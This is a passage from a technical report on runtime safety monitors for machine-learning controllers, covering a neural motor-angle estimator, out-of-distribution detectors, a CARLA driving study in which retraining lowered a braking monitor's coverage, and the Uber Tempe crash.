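| Random noise | Standard deviation up to 0.0133 | Yes |
| Time shift | Up to 8 time steps | No |
| Short disturbance | Offset of up to ±0.1 | Yes |
| Omission | Inputs at zero for 1 to 4 steps | Yes |
| Stuck input | Inputs frozen for 1 to 8 steps | Yes |

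The last three results are weaker than they look because those disturbances affected only about 1 percent of the data. The network could have got every disturbed estimate completely wrong and still passed, as long as the errors did not spread to later estimates.

The criterion also doesn't limit how large the remaining errors are or when they occur. A controller that makes 10,000 angle estimates in one second could meet it with 500 of them outside the tolerance. The rotor's inertia smooths out these errors if they are small and scattered, but 500 in a row last 50 ms, or five full turns.

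Converting the trained network into code for the chip adds a further error, for which Scholz and colleagues allow 1 degree. Their stated limit of 0.005 for the mean squared error is inconsistent with this, since it would permit a typical error of nearly 6 degrees. The inconsistency is harmless because the measured mean squared error corresponds to a typical error of only about 0.14 degrees.

### A check that a wrong angle passes

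The squares of an angle's sine and cosine add up to 1, so a monitor can check the network's output against this rule. (This example is this report's own, not the white paper's.) If the network returns 0.3 and 0.4, the squares add up to 0.25. No angle has that sine and cosine, so the monitor can reject the output.

Now suppose the true angle is θ and the network returns the sine and cosine of θ + d. The check gives

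$$\sin^2(\theta+d)+\cos^2(\theta+d)=1$$

for every d, so the monitor accepts the output however wrong the angle is. In the simple model of a motor with magnets on the rotor's surface, a controller that wants a torque of T₀ then gets

$$T = T_0\cos d.$$

An error of 3 degrees costs 0.14 percent of the torque. An error of 60 degrees halves it, and one of 120 degrees produces half the intended torque in the opposite direction. (These are electrical degrees, which pass faster than the shaft's own if the rotor has several pairs of poles.)

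An engineer could verify this check completely and run it on ASIL D hardware. The integrity premise would then hold, but the specification premise would fail, because an output can satisfy the invariant and still cause the harm. The check establishes only that the output is consistent, which can reveal a memory fault that has corrupted one of the two numbers.

Comparing each estimate with the previous one is a better check. In 0.1 ms, a shaft at 6,000 rpm turns 3.6 degrees, so a monitor could reject a sudden jump of 60 degrees, but it would miss an error that grows slowly. The network in MathWorks' *Neural Network Based Position Estimation for Field-Oriented Control of PMSM* may be prone to such errors because it uses its previous sine and cosine estimates as inputs to the next one. During training it receives the true previous values, so it isn't trained on inputs that contain its own errors.

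### Torque, current and speed

An invariant for the motor should describe what the motor does. The invariant most closely tied to the harm is that torque stays near the commanded value and never acts in the wrong direction. Few machines have a torque sensor, so the monitor has to calculate torque from other measurements.

The usual calculation uses the currents and the rotor angle. If the monitor takes that angle from the network, the result will look correct no matter how wrong the angle is, because the controller adjusts the currents to make this same calculation match the command.

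A limit on the total current doesn't detect the error either, at least initially, because the controller sends the same amount of current in the wrong direction. If the controller is trying to hold a constant speed, it will raise the current, but only after the motor starts to slow down. With an error of 60 degrees, it needs twice the normal current. With an error of 120 degrees, extra current brakes the motor harder, so the current keeps rising until it reaches the limit.

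How long that takes depends on inertia. The table assumes the test motor at 6,000 rpm with a load of 0.004 Nm, an invented inertia of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ kg m² and a controller that does not react.

| Angle error | Torque, share of command | Mechanical power | Time until speed is 2% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | 99.9% | 2.5 W | 5.7 s |
| 60° | 50% | 1.3 W | 16 ms |
| 90° | 0 | 0 W | 8 ms |
| 120° | −50% | −1.3 W | 5 ms |

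If the monitor waits another 10 ms to confirm the deviation, it detects the reversed torque after 15 ms, or one and a half turns. That is probably fast enough for a small motor on a bench.

A car has far more inertia. Suppose the driver asks for an acceleration of 2 m/s² at 20 m/s, and the angle is wrong by 60 degrees. The car accelerates at only 1 m/s², and after 0.4 s its speed is 2 percent below the expected value. A hill with a gradient of 10 percent has almost the same effect, so the monitor would also have to measure the slope to tell the two apart. With an error of 120 degrees, the speed is 2 percent off after about 0.13 s, but the wheels receive torque in the wrong direction from the start.

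Electrical power provides a faster check. Multiplying the voltages by the currents gives the power entering the motor regardless of the rotor angle. Subtracting the heat lost in the windings leaves the mechanical power, and therefore

$$T \approx \frac{P_{\text{in}} - P_{\text{heat}}}{\omega},$$

where ω is the speed, which the monitor can get from the frequency of the currents. With an error of 120 degrees the mechanical power turns negative, which a monitor could detect within a few milliseconds even after filtering out noise. The method is poor at low speed, where heat accounts for most of the power. It also depends on the same current sensors as the network, so a sensor fault could mislead both.

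The direction of the motor's torque is easier to check than its size. In *Research on Motor Safety Monitoring Control for Powertrain Control System*, Jing, Zuo and colleagues (2025) compare the directions of the motor's torque and rotation with the position of the gear lever, and also use the rate of change of speed. Such a rule could catch the 120-degree error but not the 60-degree one, and only if the torque value does not come from the network's angle.

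Another option is to check the network's angle against a second estimate. *Temporal Regression-Based Model-Free Sensorless Control of Permanent Magnet Synchronous Motor* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the angle without a neural network and without specifying the motor's resistance, inductance or magnetic strength. The method is presented as a way to control the motor, but could also provide this check. It uses changes in current over short intervals, so a constant sensor offset, or bias, should mostly cancel out. Bias is one of the two disturbances that Infineon's network did not tolerate, so the combination is promising, though nobody seems to have tested it.

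The monitor also needs a fallback. Scholz and colleagues mention backup controllers and rule-based logic, but they report no test in which either takes over, so there is no coverage figure for this case.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

The white paper divides runtime monitoring into three levels. Component monitors examine the network's inputs and outputs, system monitors compare its output with expected behaviour and trigger a fallback, and vehicle-level managers keep the car within the conditions its designers validated. The experiments cover only component monitors, specifically those that detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that differ from the training data.

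Each detector gives an input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

where μ is the average training input and Σ describes how much the inputs vary and how they vary together. With a single input that averages 2 A and has a standard deviation of 0.5 A, a reading of 4 A has a distance of 4. With several inputs, the formula can also flag an ordinary current and an ordinary voltage that never occurred together in training. A diagonal version is cheaper to compute. The other two detectors estimate how densely the training data fill the region around an input, one with smooth curves (kernel density) and the other with histograms.

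The table gives the approximate share of inputs that each detector flagged when the disturbance was at its strongest.

| Disturbance | Alarm wanted? | Mahalanobis | Diagonal | Kernel density | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Yes | 20% | 5% | 50% | 65% |
| Random noise | Yes | 90% | 42% | 95% | 100% |
| Time shift | Yes | 78% | 5% | 75% | 65% |
| Gain | No | 60% | 18% | 78% | 83% |
| Short, omitted or stuck inputs | No | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

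The histogram detector was best at finding bias but missed about a third of the biased inputs. It also flagged 83 percent of inputs with a gain error, which the network mostly handles well. The white paper is inconsistent about gain, but its results table lists these alarms as unwanted. The diagonal detector raised the fewest unwanted alarms but missed nearly all the biased and shifted inputs.

These figures are per input, so they understate how well the detectors would handle a lasting fault. A monitor could raise an alarm only when most of the last 50 inputs look unfamiliar. This would remove most of the false alarms on undisturbed inputs, up to 3 percent of which are flagged, and still catch many lasting faults within milliseconds. It wouldn't help with changes in load, because those false alarms can last as long as the load does. At loads that should not trigger an alarm, the highest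 share of inputs flagged ranged from 35 to 90 percent, depending on the detection method.

Scholz and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar inputs may not be enough on its own and recommend adding system-level checks. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, Fraunhofer IKS's web page about the paper, claims that measures including such detectors ensure trustworthiness, which the results do not support. *Verification and Deployment of AI-Based Virtual Sensors on Infineon AURIX TC4x* (Gecic and Garcia, 2025) presents a similar detector as part of a set of methods essential for certification. That is more reasonable, since a method can be necessary without being enough. Gecic and Garcia's test bench has a brake that produces a wide range of loads for training, which should leave fewer loads unfamiliar.

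### Detectors of unusual network activity

A monitor can also check the network's internal values. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, propose recording these values on known data, grouping similar ones and drawing a box around each group. At run time, the monitor accepts a decision if the internal values fall in a box of cases the network got right, and rejects it if they fall in a box of cases it got wrong. If new inputs resemble the recorded ones, one can also make a statistical statement about how often the network errs within each box.

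This is closer to what an engineer wants because it concerns the network's errors, not just whether its inputs are unfamiliar. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) call such methods monitoring of the model's scope in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, and separate them from monitors of unfamiliar inputs and of operating conditions. They consider hand-written rules about neuron values uninformative for system safety. An engineer can't explain why neuron 212 must stay below 0.6 the way they can explain why a tank must not fill above 10 m.

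### Why an alarm does not mean danger

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the difference in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* with a simulated pole balanced on a cart. The system is safe if the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps. They trained a small network to balance the pole, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, running 100 simulations for each setting. In many settings, the motion looked very different from the training data, but the network coped with the change and the safety margin remained large.

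A network can also make dangerous errors on familiar inputs. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that the best image classifiers reach close to 91 percent accuracy on ImageNet, whose test images resemble the training images. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would raise no alarm for the roughly 9 percent that these classifiers get wrong.

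Lin and colleagues therefore propose predicting the safety margin itself and raising an alarm if it might fall below zero. Their method widens its error bounds after wrong predictions and narrows them after correct ones, so that the long-run error rate approaches a chosen target whatever the inputs are. With a 5 percent target and a typical adjustment rate of 0.01, the guarantee still allows an error rate of nearly 15 percent over the first 1,000 steps. It also covers only the average error rate, so the errors may all occur in the few seconds when the system is in danger. The monitor also requires the system's exact state, which for the motor would include the angle that the network is there to estimate.

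Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, point out that evaluations of monitors for classifiers commonly treat every misclassification as equally harmful. They instead propose measuring the hazard a monitor removes, the hazard that remains, and the loss of performance the monitor causes.

In an invented example, 90 of 100 wrong angles slightly reduce the motor's torque, with a harm of 0.01 each, and the other 10 reverse it, with a harm of 1 each. The total harm is 10.9. Monitor A catches all 90 small errors but none of the reversals, so it detects 90 percent of the errors and leaves a harm of 10. Monitor B catches 40 small errors and all 10 reversals, so it detects only 50 percent of the errors but leaves a harm of 0.5.

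Guerin and colleagues add that a result applies only to the model and conditions evaluated. Retraining the motor network could therefore invalidate a detector's scores, while a torque limit would stay correct. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes retraining the detector and revising the safety case along with the model. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is still useful as an early warning, like the assumption monitors proposed for the underwater vehicle, but the safety argument needs a separate invariant.

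### Learned controllers of communication networks

An engineer can at least name the quantity that matters in a motor, but mobile phone networks are harder because several learned controllers may act on the same equipment. One might switch off radio cells to save energy, another might reroute traffic around faults, and a third might move computing closer to users. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) reviews this field and finds that the runtime assurance layer is missing.

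Researchers have already extended Simplex to neural network controllers and to groups of agents that each have their own monitor. But Belter and Głąbowski found no general way to assure a combination of controllers that come from different developers, work at different speeds, and depend on the same changing network.

Suppose three neighbouring cells each carry 45 percent of their capacity, and the invariant is that no cell exceeds 95 percent. The energy controller proposes switching off cell 1 and moving its traffic to cell 2. Its monitor calculates a load of 90 percent and approves. At the same moment, the fault controller proposes moving traffic from cell 3 to cell 2, and its monitor also calculates 90 percent and approves. Cell 2 ends up with 135 percent. Both monitors worked correctly, but the prediction premise failed because each calculation assumed no other change to the load.

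O-RAN, an open architecture for mobile networks, already lets independently developed control applications run side by side. According to the review, its methods for resolving conflicts between them mostly follow fixed rules. They may suppress an action, or undo it only after performance has dropped. A simulated copy of the network can predict an action's effects if it closely matches the real network, but something still has to decide whether to permit the action.

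Belter and Głąbowski propose attaching to every decision the assumptions it depends on, and rechecking the decision when one of them changes. In the example, approving the first transfer would invalidate the second. The check has to be fast, since one class of O-RAN controller acts within 10 ms to 1 s. The assumptions behind a neural network's decision are also difficult to list, so they propose approximating them from known constraints, the situation at the time and the network's past behaviour. They present this as an initial model that still needs experimental evaluation.

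A simpler solution for the overloaded cell would be a single monitor that adds up all transfers to cell 2 before approving any of them. It would need no information about why either controller requested the transfer. This works when the harm occurs in one place and can be measured with one quantity, like the level in a tank. It is much harder to apply to a delay that builds up across radio links, cables and data centres under several controllers.

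## A driving controller that improved while its monitor got worse

A monitor such as the motor's torque limit stays correct after the controller is retrained, but it may prevent a smaller share of accidents. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) measured this effect in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They saved copies of a simulated driver at five stages of training and paired each copy with the same braking monitor. The last copy was the safest of the five without the monitor, but it crashed more often than the second copy when both had the monitor.

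### Five stages of one driver

The driver is a single neural network, trained by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator, that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. The monitor has no learned parts and uses lidar, which the driver does not use. It compares two consecutive scans to estimate how fast objects ahead are approaching, and triggers emergency braking when there is too little room left to stop.

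At each stage, the controller drove the same 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The default traffic was 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. A run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

To measure coverage, the researchers recorded every action the driver took in each run, then replayed the run with the monitor on. During the replay, the monitor could raise alerts at any time but could brake only in the last 2 seconds before the recorded crash. Without this limit, a false alarm early in the trip could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. If the car avoided the collision during the replay, the researchers counted the crash as prevented by the monitor. Coverage is the number of prevented crashes divided by the number of crashes without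 the monitor.

At its top speed of 50 km/h, the car covers 28 m in 2 seconds. Braking at 7.5 m/s², it would need about 13 m to stop, which leaves the monitor roughly a second to detect a stationary obstacle.

This method lets the monitor prevent crashes but never cause them, because it cannot brake anywhere else. A real monitor could also brake when the car is safe. In the experiment, the monitor raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 percent of time steps when the car was safe. At ten steps a second, 0.8 percent is nearly five alerts a minute, although several in a row may belong to one event. A car that braked hard for all of them would probably be hit from behind.

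### Fewer crashes alone, more with the monitor

These are the results with twice the usual number of vehicles:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.2784 | 0.1725 | 0.2204 | 0.2133 | 0.204 |

The monitor reduced crashes at every stage. But from stage 2 to stage 5, its coverage fell from 0.75 to 0.60, and the monitored car crashed 18 percent more often even though the driver's own crash rate fell by 26 percent.

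An engineer who measured coverage at stage 2 and reused it for stage 5 would predict 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over the four traffic levels. The actual figure was 0.174, which is 63 percent higher.

The fall in coverage is better established than the rise in crashes. The paper doesn't give the number of crashes, but each stage had 600 scenarios per traffic level, and each scenario had at most one crash. Even with 600 crashes per stage, an 18 percent rise at a single traffic level could be due to chance, while a fall in coverage from 0.75 to 0.60 almost certainly could not. The rise appeared at all four levels, which makes chance less likely, but in default traffic it was only 4 percent, about as large as the rounding error in the published figures.

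Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. Their driver was immature, and even stage 5 crashed about every 2 km in this traffic without the monitor. They trained it only once and did not distinguish a slow bump against a fence from hitting a pedestrian at full speed. The result still undermines a safety argument that reuses an old coverage figure, because such an argument depends on the effect being absent or rare.

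### Why the two factors can't be assessed separately

To see how retraining affects the formula D(1 − c) for the rate of harm, divide the demands into kinds. Let kind i occur λᵢ times per km, and let the monitor prevent a share cᵢ of the crashes it would cause. Then

$$\text{crashes per km} = \sum_i \lambda_i(1-c_i) = D(1-c),$$

where

$$D=\sum_i\lambda_i \quad\text{and}\quad c=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{D}\,c_i.$$

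Overall coverage c is therefore an average of the cᵢ, weighted by λᵢ/D. The cᵢ depend mostly on the monitor, but the weights come from the controller. Popov and Strigini examined the general problem in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (2010), for software in which a primary part does the computation and a secondary part detects its errors.

A hypothetical example shows how the measured figures could arise. Suppose the monitor prevents 90 percent of easy demands and 30 percent of hard ones.

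| Per km, doubled vehicles | Stage 2 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy demands | 0.52 | 0.255 |
| Hard demands | 0.17 | 0.255 |
| All demands | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Crashes with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Terrosi and colleagues suggest that the driver learned to handle many of the situations that used to need the monitor, and that the remaining ones were harder. This explains why coverage fell but not why crashes rose. If training had removed only easy demands on the monitor, coverage in the invented example would have fallen to 0.70 and the monitored car would have crashed 0.153 times per km, less often than at stage 2. For the crash rate to rise, the stage 5 driver must have got into some situations, more often than the stage 2 driver, that the monitor handles badly. It may have picked up a new bad habit, or it may just have driven further, since a run ended at the first crash and a better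 driver reaches parts of the route that a worse one rarely does.

Engineers can reduce test driving by assessing the two factors separately, but only if the demands come from another source, such as an earlier version of the controller or staged hazards, and that mix of demands may not match those the new controller creates. To show directly, with 95 percent confidence, that a car crashes less than once in a million km, they need about 3 million km without a crash. To show separately that demands occur less than once in 1,000 km and that the monitor handles 99.9 percent of them, they need only 3,000 km without a demand and 3,000 demands without a failure. But a controller that creates one demand every 1,000 km would have to drive 3 million km to produce those 3,000 demands.

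### Monitors that keep their coverage

The mix of demands makes no difference if the monitor handles every kind equally well. This is roughly true of a monitor that fails only when a part breaks at random. It is also true if every cᵢ is 1, which a proof establishes for demands within stated limits, as it does for the tank. The braking monitor in CARLA had no such proof, so the experiment is not evidence against monitors that have one.

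This reply is correct as long as the limits hold. When they don't, the number of crashes depends on how often the machine is outside them and what the controller is doing at the time. Retraining can change both, as with the car that learns to follow at the minimum distance.

### Training with the monitor switched on

The CARLA driver trained without its monitor. Many developers leave the monitor on during training, as Fulton and Platzer did in the cruise-control experiments.

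Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, in *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how enforcing invariants affects learning. Their agent had to cross a grid of two dark rooms, find the light switch, go through a door and reach a goal without stepping into water. Monitors enforced five invariants, such as never moving forward when facing water and never entering a room before the light is on. The agent lost a little reward for each attempted violation. They generated 150 grids and, on each, trained ten agents with the monitors and ten without.

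| Grid size | Learned the task, with monitors | Learned the task, without | Average deaths per training run, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 96% | 78% | 4,484 |
| 9 × 9 | 91% | 48% | 8,302 |
| 11 × 11 | 81% | 33% | 5,970 |
| 13 × 13 | 55% | 9% | 2,664 |
| 15 × 15 | 66% | 2% | 3,053 |

The last column counts only runs in which the agent learned the task. The monitored agents never died, and where both kinds of agent learned the task, the monitored ones learned it 39 to 55 percent faster on average.

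The zero deaths follow from the set-up, which assumes perfect perception. The faster learning is more interesting, but part of it probably has little to do with safety, because two of the five monitors did part of the task for the agent. They turned on the light and opened the door whenever the agent came across them, and both steps are needed to reach the goal. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of this help with the effect of blocking dangerous actions.

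Agents trained without a monitor can keep making dangerous mistakes after they have learned the task. Mallozzi and colleagues saw this in one of their grids, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an agent that earned a reasonable reward but still slipped into lava. In *BALLAST* (2026), which covers industrial control systems, an unmonitored agent committed up to 12 violations per episode at first and still committed two or three later. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that a controller will rarely need its monitor.

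### Do controllers come to rely on the monitor?

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to find out. They used a pendulum and a spacecraft docking task in two and three dimensions, two learning algorithms, four types of monitor and several ways of including the monitor in training. They then tested each agent 100 times, with and without its monitor. An agent depends on the monitor if it does much worse without it.

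In the docking task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from another and has to come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The monitor enforces a speed limit that is about 0.4 m/s at 100 m and falls as the spacecraft gets closer. One type of monitor checks a formula for the safe set, and another simulates the fallback from the next state. The table gives the two-dimensional results for PPO, a common learning algorithm.

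| Monitor in training | Penalty for interventions? | Success with monitor | Success without | Interventions per run | Violations per run without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | No | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Formula | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Simulation | No | 92% | 34% | 137 | 148 |
| Simulation | Yes | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the monitor, and that this is partly due to the random seed. The third row is the clearest case, but on the pendulum the corresponding agents did equally well with and without the monitor. The result in the fourth row doesn't always hold either, since in three-dimensional docking the penalty worked even with the simulating monitor. Chance also has a large effect on comparisons between rows. Agents trained with a penalty for violations but no monitor succeeded between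 68 and 93 percent of the time in four sets of runs that seem to have used the same training setup.

The success rate can also hide an agent's dependence on the monitor. In the first row, the success rate barely changes without the monitor, but the agent then breaks the speed limit in two thirds of its time steps. The agent had in effect left speed control to the monitor, so if the monitor failed, nothing else would keep the spacecraft within the limit.

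A small penalty cut interventions in that design from 242 per run to about one. This is a large gain for a safety argument because it lowers the demand rate, which the standards require engineers to demonstrate. Replacing the agent's blocked action with the monitor's action in the training data was much less successful. Agents trained this way with PPO and the formula monitor never docked, and the monitor intervened at almost every step. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) nevertheless builds on a similar correction for a controller that keeps learning on the real machine.

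More recent work mostly treats the controller and the monitor as a pair. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a controller that ignores the monitor may keep proposing actions that the monitor blocks, making the machine oscillate. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that an agent trained without a monitor acts suboptimally when one is added, and lets its own agent simulate the monitor's interventions in advance. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) learn to avoid unnecessary interventions. According to that paper, it is critical to use the same monitor in training and in operation.

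In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the controller is designed to rely on its monitor. The controller chooses how long to wait before its next command, and training with the monitor lets it wait longer, so it needs 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps. In a variant with a fixed waiting time, the monitor acted in 80.6 percent of the steps on a pendulum. Such a controller may be acceptable, but engineers can't treat its monitor as a rarely used backup when they choose the monitor's integrity level.

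These experiments could not reveal another weakness of penalizing interventions, because their monitors used the exact simulated state. If a monitor misses a hazard, it doesn't intervene, and the controller receives no penalty. Suppose a lidar monitor can't detect glass. Training will then discourage the controller from approaching walls but not glass doors, unless the simulator contains glass doors and penalizes the collision itself. The demands that remain after training could then be mostly ones the monitor misses. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using the monitor's alerts in training would worsen the loss of coverage, and it could do so in this way.

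*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) points out that a monitored controller also never experiences the situations its monitor keeps it away from. If the monitor later fails, the controller enters those situations with no training for them. The survey suggests lifting the monitor gradually as the controller becomes safer, which is reasonable in a simulator but hard to justify at a chemical plant.

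### Re-assessment after an update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the controller and monitor together every time the controller changes. Their replay method is a good basis for this. Engineers would run the new controller in simulation without the monitor, collect its crashes, and replay those crashes with the monitor on to measure its coverage of them. They would also need runs in which the monitor can brake at any time, to count the crashes it causes.

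Testing requires more driving as the controller improves, because demands become rarer. For a controller that creates one demand every 1,000 km, 3,000 demands take 3 million simulated km per version. A developer who retrains every three weeks would need about 120 simulated cars driving day and night at 50 km/h. This is feasible, but the reliability of the result is limited by how realistically the simulator models hazards and the lidar.

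Watching the cars on the road is no substitute. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) suggests tracking early signs of trouble, such as the frequency of emergency stops. This is useful for detecting a sudden change, but it would have been misleading in the CARLA experiment. With twice as many vehicles, the monitor prevented 0.52 crashes per km at stage 2 and 0.31 at stage 5. An operator counting successful emergency stops would have seen them fall by 41 percent, which would have looked like an improvement, while crashes rose by 18 percent.

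Picardi and colleagues mainly want to avoid repeating the whole safety case after each retraining, as current practice requires. In their process, the developers list the assumptions behind the safety case and set up monitors for them. When an assumption fails or someone wants to change the model, experts judge which parts of the case are affected. The developers then redo those parts, retrain the model if necessary and recreate the monitors. For a braking monitor, they could keep the proof that the brakes respond in time but would have to discard the coverage figure.

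How much work a monitor needs after retraining depends on its design. The lidar monitor in CARLA stayed valid, and only its coverage had to be measured again. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) trains a monitor for one specific road sign classifier. It adds haze and blur to images, records the classifier's accuracy at each level, and teaches a second network to recognise conditions in which accuracy falls below 70 or 40 percent. A retrained classifier might cope better with haze and worse with blur, which would make the second network's training labels wrong. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) predicts violations from the values an agent assigns to its possible actions, and retraining changes those values directly. Monitors like these have to be rebuilt before anyone can measure their coverage.

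Some developers keep a learned monitor unchanged. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), robots' control policies changed while the monitor stayed frozen, and the alarm rate after the update was between 7 and 18 percent, depending on one setting. A lower alarm rate may mean that a robot has become safer or that the monitor misses more failures, so engineers also have to count the failures it misses. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) instead regularly updates the monitor's model as the behaviour of the controller and its surroundings changes. This keeps the monitor matched to the controller, but makes it a second changing component to assess.

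Engineers can avoid measuring the new mix if they accept a pessimistic figure. They measure coverage separately for each known kind of demand and use the lowest value for all of them. In the invented split, the lowest value is 30 percent, so stage 5 would crash at most

$$0.51 \times (1-0.3) = 0.36$$

times per km. This bound holds for any mix of the two kinds, and after retraining the engineers would only have to measure the new rate of demands. But it is 75 percent higher than the measured rate of 0.204, and it doesn't cover a kind of demand that first appears in the new version.

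## Three road events that tested the fallback

The CARLA experiment did not cover what happens after a monitor stops the car. On a public road, the stopped car may be blocking an ambulance or be on top of an injured person.

The fallback failed or itself caused harm in a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in two San Francisco events in 2023 and 2025. As far as public records show, none of the vehicles had exactly the kind of monitor described so far, with a verified invariant and a separate trusted fallback. The events are therefore evidence about the fallback premise, not about complete runtime assurance.

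### What makes a state safe

A safe state is one in which a machine can remain without causing harm or needing further control. The example tank is in a safe state when its inlet valve is shut. Engineers can fit the valve with a spring that closes it whenever the power fails, so the tank stays safe even if it loses its sensors, computer and electricity at once. This design is called fail-safe, and it suits most machines that people can switch off.

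Switching off a car moving at 20 m/s doesn't make it safe, because something still has to brake and usually steer. A fail-operational design keeps enough of the system working after a failure to bring the machine to a safe state. This may take half a minute for a car and the rest of the flight for an aircraft.

Whether a stopped car is safe also depends on where it stops, since a parking bay is safer than a railway crossing. Unlike a spring on a valve, the fallback therefore needs information about its surroundings.

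### A built-in delay before braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's software was driving the modified Volvo at 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat.

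Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it mostly predicted that she would stay where she was. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to steer around her.

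The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her when that second began. Afterwards, the car braked up to its limits if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

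From 20 m/s, a stop within the limits takes about 42 m, but the road in Tempe allowed average braking of 0.92 g, which stops the car in 22 m. If a stationary obstacle appeared between those distances, the car could have stopped by braking hard, but under these rules it would wait for the operator instead. Waiting also made braking less useful, since a collision that takes too much braking to avoid at the start of the one-second wait takes even more at the end, unless the obstacle moves.

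Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the suppression began. Removing only the delay would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 km/h to roughly 50 or 55 km/h, because braking that increases at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Full braking, with 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond, would have reduced it to about 23 km/h.

The car had better chances to stop earlier. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it was about 48 m away and could have stopped within its normal limits if the software had predicted the woman's path. An obstacle monitor like the one Bansal and colleagues built, which doesn't need to classify anything, could have reacted when she entered the lane 1.5 seconds before impact. The car was then about 28 m away and needed about 25 m to stop.

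Volvo's own emergency braking was the closest thing the car had to an independent monitor, but it was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies gave the NTSB two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. (ASTM F3269 gives that second job to a trusted switch.)

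Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are encouraging but probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Volvo also specified the pedestrian function only for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed at the time.

Uber's design treated a car with an attentive operator as a safe fallback, but the operator spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. It is hard for a person to stay alert for an emergency that almost never happens, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

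Learned components probably made the failure more likely, since learned classifiers often switch between classes when an object looks unusual. But the system discarded old positions, made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and waited a second before braking because of design rules, which a programmer could also attach to a detector with no learned parts.

### Why false alarms weaken monitors

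Uber said it added the delay because false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The concern was reasonable. The NTSB counted 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The figures don't show how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking.

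Suppose a monitor reports 1,000 false emergencies for every real one, and each needless hard stop has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a rear-end collision. Braking immediately then causes two rear-end collisions for every pedestrian it saves, which many people would accept. If retraining makes real emergencies ten times rarer, but the false alarms come from the monitor's own sensors and continue at the same rate, braking causes 20 rear-end collisions for every pedestrian it saves. Improving the controller can therefore increase the pressure to delay the monitor, raise its threshold or switch it off, even though the monitor is as accurate as before.

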